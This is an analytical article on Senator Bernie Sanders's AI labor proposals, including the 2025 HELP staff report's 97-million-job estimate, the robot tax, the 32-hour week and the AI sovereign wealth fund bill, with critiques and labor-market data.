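# Bernie Sanders's AI labor agenda: the 2025 jobs report, the robot tax and the 32-hour week

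## What Sanders argues and what he has proposed

Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, argues that artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics could eliminate tens of millions of American jobs within about a decade. He wants Congress to ensure that workers share in the economic gains from the technology through higher incomes, ownership of companies and more free time. His two best-known proposals are a robot tax, which would apply to automation used in place of workers, and a 32-hour workweek with no loss in pay. In 2026 he also proposed a public stake in AI companies and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass human abilities.

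Sanders has made much of this case from the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which handles labor law. He chaired it until Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, then became its ranking member, the senior member on the minority side. A ranking member has staff but does not set the committee's agenda. Democrats won back the Senate in November 2026, and days later Sanders said he intended to reclaim the chair, as Robinson reported in *Vermont’s Sen. Bernie Sanders poised to get back powerful committee chair* (2026). He would take over in January 2027.

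The chair would let him hold hearings, as Gioino noted in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026). He could also decide which bills the committee works on, but he could not bring a bill to the Senate floor, which is mostly up to the majority leader. He would have no control over bills that belong to other committees, such as a robot tax, which would start in the Finance Committee because it is a tax bill. The 32-hour week falls to HELP because it would change labor law.

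Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Budget reconciliation lets a simple majority pass taxes and spending, but it seldom works for labor rules. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian kept a $15 minimum wage out of a reconciliation bill. The robot tax would therefore be easier to pass than the shorter week, but it is outside the jurisdiction of Sanders's committee. His committee does handle bills on working hours, but the shorter week would probably need Republican votes, and President Trump could veto either proposal.

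### The case in his own terms

*The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (Senate HELP Committee minority staff, 2025), dated October 6, is the fullest statement of Sanders's argument. His staff wrote it at his direction as ranking member, and it is not a finding of the whole committee or the Senate. On the same day, Fox News ran his op-ed *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires* (Sanders, 2025), which put the case to a more conservative audience.

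American workers have become far more productive since the early 1970s, but Sanders argues that nearly all of the gain went to people at the top and that AI will repeat this faster. The staff report calls AI and automation used in place of workers "artificial labor", and it contrasts the industrial revolution, which took more than a century, with a change that could take less than ten years. Sanders writes that "maybe" the billionaires who pay for the technology want to raise living standards for people who live paycheck to paycheck, "but I doubt it." He expects them to cut labor costs and keep the savings.

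Sanders's argument is most forceful on where displaced workers would go. In earlier waves of automation, a factory worker could in principle retrain for an office job. The staff report points out that retraining fails if software takes the office jobs too, including the programming jobs that politicians used to recommend. Sanders supports bringing factories home, but he cautions fellow supporters that new plants do little for workers if robots staff them.

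Senate HELP Committee minority staff searched investor calls and filings for evidence that companies intend this. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it expected headcount in its operations division to fall by about 10% over five years while the business grew by more than 25%. UPS reported handling the same volume of packages in a quarter with three million fewer hours of work. Aurora, a driverless-truck company, listed "no workers compensation" among the advantages of its product. These statements are better evidence of what managers hope for than of what has already happened, because the report sets them beside layoff totals without showing that AI caused the layoffs. The report's summary also quotes Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy's expectation that AI will shrink the corporate workforce, but omits his remarks, included later in the report, that more people will do "other types of jobs"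 and that the net effect is hard to know.

Sanders argues in the report that there is "nothing inevitable about the impact of technology on our society" and that the outcome depends on choices, which corporate executives now mostly make. The report's headline estimate is that AI and automation could replace 97 million jobs in ten years. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the question of who gets the savings would remain, but the urgency and the scale of his remedies would be harder to justify.

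### Did workers' pay fall?

The historical premise is the part of Sanders's argument that can be tested against existing data. According to the staff report, productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370% since 1973, while real wages, meaning wages adjusted for inflation, have fallen by nearly $30 a week. According to the press release for Sanders's September 2026 workweek bill, however, wages had risen by 33.7% and productivity by 93.2% since 1979. Wages lag behind productivity in both accounts, but they fall only in the first.

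Most of the conflict comes from how each figure measures pay. The staff report uses average weekly earnings, which depend on hours as well as the hourly rate. These workers' average week shrank from about 37 hours in 1973 to about 34 in 2025, partly because more people work part-time or in services. Their average pay in 2025 was a little over $1,000 a week, so a loss of $30 is a fall of about 3%. Because the week also became 9% shorter, the same numbers imply that real hourly pay rose by roughly 6%, a small gain for half a century of economic growth.

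Measured pay growth also depends on the starting year. Real weekly pay for this group was close to its postwar peak in 1973, but inflation had reduced it by 1979, so a comparison that begins in 1979 shows more growth than one that begins in 1973.

The choice of price index also affects the result, and the report's footnote does not name the one it used. The standard consumer price index overstated inflation in the late 1970s because of how it then counted house prices and mortgage rates. The index that the Federal Reserve prefers has risen more slowly over the whole period. Over fifty years the gap between the two grows to more than 20%, enough to turn a 3% fall into a clear rise.

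The report's wage series covers production and nonsupervisory employees, about four-fifths of the private workforce, and leaves out most managers, while its productivity series covers everyone. Since pay at the top grew faster, a wage series that also covered everyone would show a smaller gap between pay and productivity. Counting employer health insurance and pensions would shrink the gap further. A gain of about a third since 1979 is within the range that hourly measures of ordinary workers' pay tend to show, particularly when they include benefits.

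The profit figure is also hard to compare directly with the wage figure, because it is a total and the wage figure is an average. The United States has about twice as many payroll jobs as in 1973, so a 370% rise in total profits is roughly 130% per job, a little less than the rise in productivity. Profits alone therefore cannot account for the missing pay, a good deal of which went to highly paid employees.

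Sanders's broader point holds up better than the $30 figure. On nearly every measure, the pay of a typical worker has grown more slowly than productivity. The staff report also cites better evidence for its purpose than the fall in weekly pay. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attributed between 50% and 70% of the change in the US wage structure over four decades to relative wage declines among groups that did routine tasks in fast-automating industries. That finding connects automation directly to inequality, though largely to inequality between workers. The report also says that $79 trillion in wealth was "redistributed" from the bottom 90% to the top 1%, but the RAND Corporation paper it draws on measured income. The figure is the difference between what the bottom 90% earned and what they would have earned if income shares had stayed at their 1975 levels.

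### The remedies

The staff report answers with a long program. Its main items are these:

| Aim | What the report proposes |
|---|---|
| Time | A 32-hour week with no loss in pay; overtime rights for every worker; at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave and 7 paid sick days a year |
| Ownership | At least 20% of the stock of large companies for their workers, over ten years; severance in shares for people who lose jobs to AI; at least $10 billion to help workers buy businesses; a ban on stock buybacks |
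| Control | Workers to elect at least 45% of the directors of large companies |
| Bargaining | Union recognition once a majority sign cards; penalties for employers who interfere; repeal of two laws that restrict strikes, the Taft-Hartley Act and the Railway Labor Act |
| Security | A minimum wage of at least $17 an hour; guaranteed pensions; broader unemployment insurance; notice of smaller layoffs, with a duty to report when automation is the cause |
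| Taxes | A robot tax, with the revenue going to affected workers; an end to tax breaks that favor spending on machines over spending on workers |

Little of this is new. Sanders campaigned for president on the 20% stock requirement and the 45% of board seats in 2019, and he has supported easier union elections for decades. A skeptic could fairly say that AI has given him a new reason for a program he already wanted. A supporter could reply that if the worry is about who holds power when a new technology arrives, measures that shift power to workers are the relevant ones, however old they are. Only the robot tax, the change to tax breaks, the severance in shares and the layoff notices depend on automation. The notices are the most modest of the four and perhaps the most useful in the short run, since they would produce data on how many jobs companies cut because of AI.

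### From jobs to the control of AI

In his 2023 book *It's OK to Be Angry About Capitalism*, Sanders backed taxing companies that replace workers with robots. In March 2024 he introduced a bill for a 32-hour week and held a hearing on it. The bill never reached a floor vote, although he chaired the Senate HELP Committee at the time and Democrats had the majority. The October 2025 staff report tied the two ideas to AI.

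In 2026 Sanders extended the agenda beyond the workplace. He called for cooperation with China on AI safety and a moratorium on new data centers, the large computing sites that AI depends on. In June he proposed a fund that would take a public stake in AI companies and, according to Gioino, pay Americans $1,000 a year. In September he introduced a new workweek bill and, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The act would prohibit superintelligence and set up a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

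The two September bills respond to different fears. The case for a shorter week is that AI will work as intended and make companies richer, so the problem is how to divide the proceeds. The ban is meant for the possibility that people lose control of the technology, which would be a more urgent problem than dividing the proceeds. Sanders holds both views, which are compatible but compete for attention.

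His plans for the chairmanship suggest which proposals come first. On November 18, 2026, he told reporters that universal health care would be the priority (Campbell, *Sanders: ‘Medicare for All’ will be HELP priority*, 2026). On the same call he promised oversight investigations and a "hard look at the impact of AI and robotics" (Shutt, *Sen. Bernie Sanders Vows to Revive ‘Medicare for All’ Debate*, 2026). Castillo's *Bernie Sanders Outlines Plan to Advance "Medicare for All"* (2026), an account of Sanders's interview with the Associated Press, also lists a $20 minimum wage, stronger union rights and three AI measures: the data center moratorium, a pause on advanced systems and the superintelligence ban.

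Neither the robot tax nor the 32-hour week appears among the priorities in any of these reports. As far as the public record shows, Sanders has not dropped either proposal, and he had put forward the workweek bill only two months before. But he did not lead with the shorter week, even though it is the large AI-related proposal that his own committee could take up. A "hard look" most likely means hearings.

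Two weeks later, he went further on control in a Senate speech on December 2, calling AI a national emergency and asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor*, previewed his prepared remarks, in which he warned that AI could threaten human survival as well as the economy and cited the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio on the risk of extinction. The threat to jobs was one of several dangers he raised. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, quoted him granting that the experts' fears might prove misplaced but saying he would "rather be safe than sorry".

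The declaration had no legal force because, as Gioino pointed out, only a president can formally declare a national emergency. The superintelligence bill had not moved since the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in 2027. Unless the Senate sends it elsewhere, he will again depend on the Commerce chair to advance it.

Free-market critics expect new work to replace the old, as it did when farming fell from about 40% of American employment in 1900 to under 2% today, and they worry that taxes on automation would slow the growth that creates those jobs. Some AI executives sound closer to Sanders. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and he has suggested a tax on the use of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed in 2021 that large companies pay a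 tax in shares into a national fund for all adult citizens.

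## Could AI eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs?

The staff report's estimate of 97 million jobs lost in ten years equals about 57% of the roughly 170 million that exist now. Senate HELP Committee minority staff produced the estimate by asking GPT-4.1, one of the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT, which job tasks machines could take over. The evidence so far points to much smaller losses, though it is too early to rule out large ones over a decade.

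### How the staff reached 97 million

The staff began with O*NET, a federal database that lists the tasks in each occupation. It had detailed lists for 774 occupations, with 11,905 core tasks and 3,733 supplemental ones, or 15,638 in total. They asked GPT-4.1 to rate whether each task would be not automatable, automatable with a human in the loop, partially automatable or fully automatable within ten years. The question covered robots and other machines as well as software.

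Next they combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice. They converted each score into a percentage of workers displaced, multiplied that by the occupation's 2023 employment, and added up the results across occupations. They did not publish the values they gave to the four ratings or the formula for converting scores into percentages.

An invented occupation shows why the formula matters. Suppose 100,000 parcel clerks each do four tasks, and the four ratings are worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These values are only illustrative.

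| Task | Weight | Rating | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort parcels | 2 (core) | Fully automatable | 1 | 2 |
| Answer customers' questions | 2 (core) | Partially automatable | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Write damage reports | 1 (supplemental) | Automatable with a human in the loop | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Calm angry customers | 1 (supplemental) | Not automatable | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 3.67 and the weights add up to 6, so the score is 0.61. The same ratings can give different job losses, depending on how automation affects staffing. If the score means 61% of the jobs disappear, 61,000 clerks are out of work. If employers cut staff only for fully automatable tasks, the score is 2/6 and the loss is about 33,000. If a job disappears only when machines can do every part of it, the loss is zero.

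The largest real entry is for fast-food and counter workers, with 89% of jobs replaced, or 3,310,372, which implies a workforce of about 3.7 million. The job figure is therefore an employment count multiplied by a model's rough estimate, and is less precise than it looks.

The same division shows that the staff seem to have counted some workers twice. They list home health aides and personal care aides separately, with losses of 40% and 25%, and each entry implies a workforce of about 3.9 million. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes one employment figure for the two occupations combined, nearly 4 million. Double counting would add between 1 million and 1.6 million jobs to the total, a small error next to 97 million. The gap between the two percentages is more troubling, because both groups do much the same work, helping people to wash, dress and eat.

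### Exposure is not displacement

The staff adapted their method from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which measured how exposed work across the US economy is to large language models. The study counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time needed to do it without lowering the quality. By the study's main measure, about 80% of workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

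Eloundou and colleagues wrote that their measure does not distinguish between helping workers and replacing them, and they did not predict how fast employers would adopt the technology. The Senate staff instead asked about automation within ten years and treated the answers as a measure of jobs lost.

Suppose software lets a ten-person accounting firm do all its work in half the time. The firm could lay off five people, or it could cut its prices, attract twice as many clients and still need all ten. If the software cost more than five salaries, the firm would probably not buy it. A forecast of job losses has to estimate these responses, as well as the jobs that appear elsewhere in the economy, but the staff's calculation includes none of them.

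Steidler stresses new jobs more than any of the report's other omissions in *Senator Sanders’ Doom Campaign on AI and Jobs*, a commentary for the Lexington Institute think tank. He points out that the country once had hundreds of thousands of telephone operators and that other work replaced theirs. The staff warn that machines could take the new jobs too. They cite research by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who found that automation removed work faster than new tasks created it between 1987 and 2016. That is a good reason not to assume that replacement work will appear on its own. Still, US payrolls grew by about 40 million over those years, so even a long period of unfavorable automation did not shrink total employment.

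The staff's estimate also depends heavily on robots. About half of the losses in the staff's list of the twenty hardest-hit occupations are in mainly physical jobs, such as stocking shelves, cleaning and nursing. Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including short-order cooks, dishwashers and cafeteria attendants. They considered only language models and related software, so their result does not contradict the 89% estimate for fast food. Progress in chatbots is weak evidence of when a robot could clean a hospital room for less than a janitor's wage.

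Model ratings also depend on how the prompt is worded. Eloundou and colleagues used human ratings for their main results, but they also tried two slightly different prompts on GPT-4. Average exposure was 33% with one and 26% with the other. A proportionally similar shift would change the Senate estimate by about 20 million jobs. The Senate staff don't describe collecting human ratings or trying a second prompt.

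The report concedes that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and that its analysis has "all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT." It calls the result "one potential future," in which corporations push ahead aggressively. That is a fair description of a scenario, but the report's subtitle leaves out these caveats, warning only that AI "could destroy" nearly 100 million jobs. Axios presented the scenario as a finding in its headline, *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*.

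### Rinehart's objections

Three days after the report, Will Rinehart (2025) published the most detailed critique, *Senator Sanders’ AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality*, for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He attacks the robot tax and raises three objections about jobs and inequality.

One objection is that 100 million jobs would be a small share of normal turnover over a decade. Rinehart writes that 4 to 6 million American jobs end in a typical month, which makes 480 to 720 million in a decade, so 100 million would be about a fifth of the total or less. His monthly range matches the BLS figures for separations, but a separation is a person leaving a job, and most of those people quit. When a cook quits and the restaurant hires another, BLS records a separation although the job still exists, whereas in the staff's scenario a machine does the cooking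 and the restaurant hires nobody.

Layoffs are a better comparison. They run at about 1.7 million a month, and losing 97 million jobs over ten years would add about 810,000. The total, about 2.5 million a month, would be close to the level in early 2009, during the worst of the Great Recession, and would last for a decade. Rinehart is right that the labor market moves huge numbers of people between jobs, and many displaced workers would find new ones, but on worse terms than people who leave by choice. Goldman Sachs research found that displaced workers were taking about five weeks longer to find a job (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

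Rinehart also faults the staff for ignoring studies in which AI tools helped the weakest performers most, in fields such as customer support, legal work and software development. The staff should have discussed these studies, since inequality is central to Sanders's case about wages. But the studies compare workers who already have jobs and access to AI, so they do not show how many people an employer will want once a beginner with AI performs almost as well as a veteran, or how the firm will divide the savings.

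His point about earlier forecasts is a stronger objection. He notes that estimates of the share of jobs at risk from automation fell from 47% to 9% after a small change in method, and he attributes them to the University of Oxford and the consulting firm PwC. The 47% estimate is from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, but the 9% estimate is from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who published it through the OECD in 2016. In 2017, PwC estimated 38% for the United States.

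The misattribution does not weaken the argument. Frey and Osborne judged whole occupations, while Arntz and her coauthors used survey data on what individual workers did and found that most jobs included something hard to automate. The Senate staff also looked at tasks, but they used one standard list for each occupation, which hides differences between workers in the same occupation. Frey and Osborne first published their estimate in 2013 and suggested a timeframe of perhaps a decade or two. US payrolls have grown by more than 20 million jobs since then.

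### Company layoffs and the October 2025 hearing

For several of the companies whose layoffs the staff listed beside statements about AI, the details fit other explanations at least as well.

In late 2022 and early 2023, Amazon announced the 27,000 layoffs on the staff's list as it reversed its pandemic hiring. Jassy's memo about AI and the size of the workforce came more than two years later. When the company announced another 14,000 corporate cuts in October 2025, he said AI was not yet the main reason.

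Walmart is a more plausible case, because it told investors that automated systems handled more than half of its fulfillment center volume. But the 70,000 jobs it cut over five years are about 3% of its workforce, so it could have cut them just by not replacing everyone who left.

The report's summary presents UnitedHealth's buyouts, meant to remove at least 30,000 workers, alongside the company's expectation that "AI will direct over half of our calls." The full sentence, quoted later in the report, ends "to the best resource during 2025." The company was describing software that routes calls. It had also just missed its profit forecast, which was reason enough to cut costs.

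The staff also cite a World Economic Forum survey in which 40% of employers planned to reduce their workforces because of AI. They leave out the forum's projection, in the same publication, of a net gain of 78 million jobs worldwide by 2030. Far fewer companies were already cutting jobs because of AI than planned to. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*, the bank's investment bankers reported that 11% of their clients were doing so.

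The Senate HELP Committee held a hearing on AI on October 9, 2025. Its Republican chair, Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, expected AI to disrupt the workforce but said "it does not have to be a bad disruption," according to remarks the committee published. Of the five witnesses listed by ACTE (2025), a career-education association, two gave detailed testimony on work.

Even Juliet Schor, a Boston College sociologist who supports the 32-hour week, called the evidence on language models mixed and told senators, "We really do not know and will not for some time" (Schor 2025). She cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which unemployment rose most between 2022 and 2025 in the occupations most exposed to AI. She advised preparing for the worst case without assuming that it will happen. This argument is a stronger basis for Sanders's policies than the 97 million figure because it does not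 depend on any single forecast.

Carlos Aramayo, president of a Boston-based local of the hospitality union UNITE HERE, said grab-and-go technology had already eliminated jobs at Fenway Park for beer sellers, who could earn more than $500 in tips at a single game, MeriTalk reported. In his written statement, Aramayo (2025) borrowed Acemoglu's term "so-so" technologies for machines that are just good enough to replace a worker but do not raise productivity. Such machines are a problem for optimistic forecasts because a checkout kiosk that barely lowers costs also does little to lower prices or raise demand, so it creates few jobs to replace the ones it removes.

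Aramayo also described jobs that survived but got worse, a harm that a count of lost jobs does not include. Scheduling software sent one hotel housekeeper back and forth between two floors four times in a shift of 11 rooms.

### What the job market shows so far

Spread evenly, the staff's forecast means 9.7 million lost jobs a year, and nothing close to that has happened. In November 2026, unemployment was 4.0% and payrolls fell by 6,000, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). Over the previous year, the economy had added an average of 67,000 jobs a month (J News Network, *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports*, 2026).

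The labor market is weak, and the unemployment rate understates the weakness. The labor force shrank by about 1 million over the year, and people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. But weak hiring has many possible causes, and economists can trace only a small part of it to AI.

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count includes only cuts that companies blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include cuts that companies would have made anyway. Goldman's broader estimate, from June 2026, was that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries it affects. That is less than 2% of the average monthly pace implied by the staff's projection of nearly 100 million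 lost jobs. Announced cuts have also fluctuated, with employers citing AI for a record 38,579 in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

The clearest damage is among young workers. An August 2026 study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been, according to *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026). The lab's first study, a year earlier, used payroll records from ADP and found a relative decline of 13%. Employers can produce a gap like this without layoffs, by hiring fewer beginners. The effect of AI is hard to separate from other influences, such as the end of the pandemic boom in tech hiring.

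Those results fit part of Dario Amodei's May 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs. He also warned then that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years. In today's labor force that would be 17 to 34 million people, compared with 6.9 million in November 2026. A year and a half after his warning, entry-level work has weakened in the fields exposed to AI, but overall unemployment is still far below the range he said it could reach by 2030.

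Goldman itself expects larger losses later. Its economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers, or about 15 million people, over a decade (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That is less than a sixth of the staff's number but would still be an enormous disruption. Briggs also found that companies tend to automate when the economy slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady during expansions and dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. If AI follows that pattern, low losses before the next recession are a poor guide to the total.

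AI has also improved since the staff ran their analysis. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the best models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress makes the staff's figures for office work, such as 54% of software developers and 64% of accountants, more plausible now, but it lends much less support to their figures for fast food or nursing. Adoption is still incomplete, with a quarter of US workplaces using AI in the latest Census Bureau survey. So far, capabilities have grown much faster than job losses, as critics of the exposure method would expect, but much of the effect may still be ahead.

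Losses that build up gradually would be hard to see at first. If annual losses doubled every year and totaled 97 million over ten years, the first year's would be about 95,000, slightly less than Goldman's current estimate implies. The last year's would be nearly 49 million, which is hard to imagine in any economy. Annual losses would pass 1.5 million by the fifth year, around 2030, and by then the payroll data should show whether anything like the staff's scenario is under way.

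## Should automation or AI companies be taxed?

Sanders has called for a robot tax, but he has never published a rate or specified which machines it would cover. The AI tax bill he introduced in June 2026 would instead transfer half the stock of large AI companies to a public fund. That could spread AI wealth more widely, but it would have little effect on whether an employer hires a person or buys a machine. Economists offer some support for a small, temporary tax on automation, and more for changing tax rules that favor machines over workers.

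### What the 2025 report proposed

Companies can deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they buy it, a rule known as expensing or bonus depreciation. Senate HELP Committee minority staff propose ending this rule and estimate that doing so would raise about $1.5 trillion over ten years. They also propose a "direct excise tax on these technologies," meaning AI and automation, but do not give a rate or define the technologies. It is also unclear who would pay, because their summary describes a tax on large corporations and their detailed proposal describes a tax on the technology.

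The report does not propose a charge for each job that a company replaces, although some press accounts said it did. Bill de Blasio, then mayor of New York, proposed a similar charge in 2019, under which large companies would pay five years of payroll taxes for each job they automated away. The wider idea of a robot tax became prominent in 2017, when Bill Gates suggested taxing a robot about as much as the worker it replaced. The European Parliament rejected a robot tax that year. South Korea reduced a tax break for automation, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax, although it did not tax robots.

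A fast write-off mainly lets a company get its tax savings sooner. A company that buys a $100,000 machine saves $21,000 in federal corporate tax whether it deducts the cost at once or over five years. Spread over five years, those savings are worth about $19,100 today at a 5% annual discount rate. The immediate deduction is worth about $1,900 more, or roughly 2% of the machine's price. That could decide a close case, but it would rarely be the main reason to automate.

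Ending the write-offs would raise the most money in the early years, because companies would have to wait longer for their deductions. The $1.5 trillion figure comes from a 2020 Tax Policy Center analysis of Sanders's tax plans, so it predates the 2025 tax law that made the write-offs more generous.

### The AI wealth fund bill

Sanders said in October 2025 that he would introduce a robot tax bill, "Not tomorrow, but we will," according to the Washington Examiner's *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI* (2025). On June 18, 2026, he introduced S. 4825, the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which went to the Finance Committee. The bill's tax is legally an excise tax, but companies would pay it in shares. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have introduced a separate robot tax bill.

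The bill would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment, AI services or advanced robotics. Each company would have to issue enough new shares for the government to own half. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, reducing its existing owners' stake from 100% to 50%. The government would get half of every class of stock, so a founder who controls a company through shares with extra votes would lose half of that voting power.

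Sanders calls the tax one-time, but it would apply again whenever a company issued more stock, including stock for employees. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the fund owns half, and the company sells new shares to raise $10 billion. It must give the fund as many shares as it sells. The new investors then hold stock worth $10 billion, the fund's stake grows from $50 billion to $55 billion, and the original private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. That $5 billion loss is a strong reason to borrow instead or to invest less.

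Sanders's bill would reach well beyond OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, described it as a tax on those companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* lists Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies it would cover, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* adds Tesla, Waymo and Dell. Sanders's estimate of a $7 trillion fund implies AI businesses worth $14 trillion, which would be hard to reach without chipmakers and cloud companies.

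AI companies that also run other businesses would have 90 days to split off their AI operations. The new AI company could not have a parent with other businesses or share directors with a non-AI company. Google would have to split off its AI models and data centers, although its search engine and advertising depend on them. Large corporate spin-offs often take a year or more even when the businesses are easy to separate.

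A seven-member commission would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with no more than four from the same party. The commission would also place directors on company boards, and these directors would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety even when these conflicted with profit. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a shareholder proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one alone.

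Sanders said in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* that commissioners could use this power to stop decisions that would cause widespread job loss. But they would have votes only at AI companies, so they would have no say in a bank's decision to replace its clerks with software.

### Where would the $1,000 come from?

Sanders's office estimates that the fund could initially pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year (Reason's headline incorrectly says a month). Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million people.

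Sanders said the money would come from company dividends. The fund would own half of each company, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive $350 billion. All S&P 500 companies together paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Many AI developers make no profit, and profitable technology companies often reinvest most of what they earn, so the first payments would probably be far below $1,000 unless the fund sold shares. Congress would also have to approve the spending, and it could choose health care or housing over checks.

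When reporters asked about unprofitable companies, Sanders replied that the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting it" (Munis, 2026, *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*). He is right that taxpayers would not lose a purchase price, but people who relied on the payments could still lose income. The bill he announced in September might itself reduce that income. It would pause advanced AI development, according to the Associated Press, and a pause would probably lower the value of the companies in the fund.

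The fund would also take shares from ordinary savers, as Axios points out, because pension funds and 401(k) accounts own stock in these companies. A family of four with $30,000 in retirement funds, a third of it in AI companies, would lose about $5,000 once and could receive up to $4,000 a year if the fund made its full payments. With full payments, most families would gain more than they lost, because the richest tenth of households own nearly 90% of household-owned stock in the US. If dividends were small, many savers could wait years to break even.

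### Would a tax save jobs?

Suppose a warehouse can employ a worker for $50,000 a year or lease a robot for $45,000. A 20% robot tax would raise the cost of the robot to $54,000, so the warehouse would keep the worker. Under S. 4825, the robot would probably still cost about $45,000, because the share transfer wouldn't change which price earns its maker the most profit. The public would own half of that profit. The repeated charge on new stock could raise prices indirectly by discouraging investment.

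The robot tax would also lead the warehouse to spend $50,000 on work that a machine could do for $45,000, costing the economy $5,000 a year to preserve one job. The economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, governments should not tax the inputs that businesses use. They should instead let businesses produce as efficiently as possible, then redistribute through taxes on income and spending. This production-efficiency argument is the main theoretical case against a robot tax, but it assumes that governments can adjust those other taxes precisely enough to redistribute as intended.

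João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles dropped that assumption in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, the government cannot set a separate income tax for workers in routine jobs, so a robot tax can help by supporting those workers' wages. The tax should be temporary, because younger people can train for other occupations. The best rate starts at about 5% and falls to zero as the workers who cannot switch retire.

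Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated a similarly modest best rate, between 1% and 3.7%, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). They weighed the effect of robots on wage inequality against the output lost when a tax discourages their use. At 3.7%, the warehouse's robot would cost about $46,700 and would still replace the worker. A tax that small would slow automation only where the choice between a robot and a worker was already close.

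*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), by Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, which Sanders's staff cite, provides better support for the other half of his plan. The economists estimated that taxes took 25.5% to 33.5% of labor income, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts. This gap can make a machine profitable even when it is no more productive than a worker. They also estimated that taxing labor less and capital more could raise employment by about 4%. In their model, a special tax on automation was useful mainly if the government could not make that broader change.

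Both sides of the debate over write-offs say they want a neutral tax code. In *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation wants to keep immediate write-offs and tax the resulting profits, while the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy wants rules that treat automation and labor about equally. Companies already deduct wages in the year they pay them, so an immediate deduction for machines looks neutral from the company's side. But the current rules favor machines once payroll and income taxes are counted. An employer who pays a $50,000 salary also owes $3,825 in payroll tax, and the worker owes payroll and income taxes too.

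More advanced AI could shift the debate from protecting jobs to funding the government. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue, and much of that comes from wages. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood consider what would happen if machines could do virtually all paid work. They argue that governments could at first rely more on consumption taxes, which people who live on profits would still pay. If AI systems later used most of the economy's resources themselves, governments would have to tax those systems directly, while keeping the taxes low enough to avoid stunting future growth.

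### Rival designs

Several Democrats in Congress have proposed taxes that are smaller than Sanders's share transfer and more specific than his robot tax.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Rate | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casar, Foushee and Jacobs | AI tokens or AI revenue | 2% of token value or 3% of revenue, rising with unemployment | Public jobs program |
| Wyden | Receipts of data center operators | Low single digits | Undecided, with priority for people harmed by AI |
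| Warren | Energy used by data centers | Unspecified | Health care, education and jobs, among other things |

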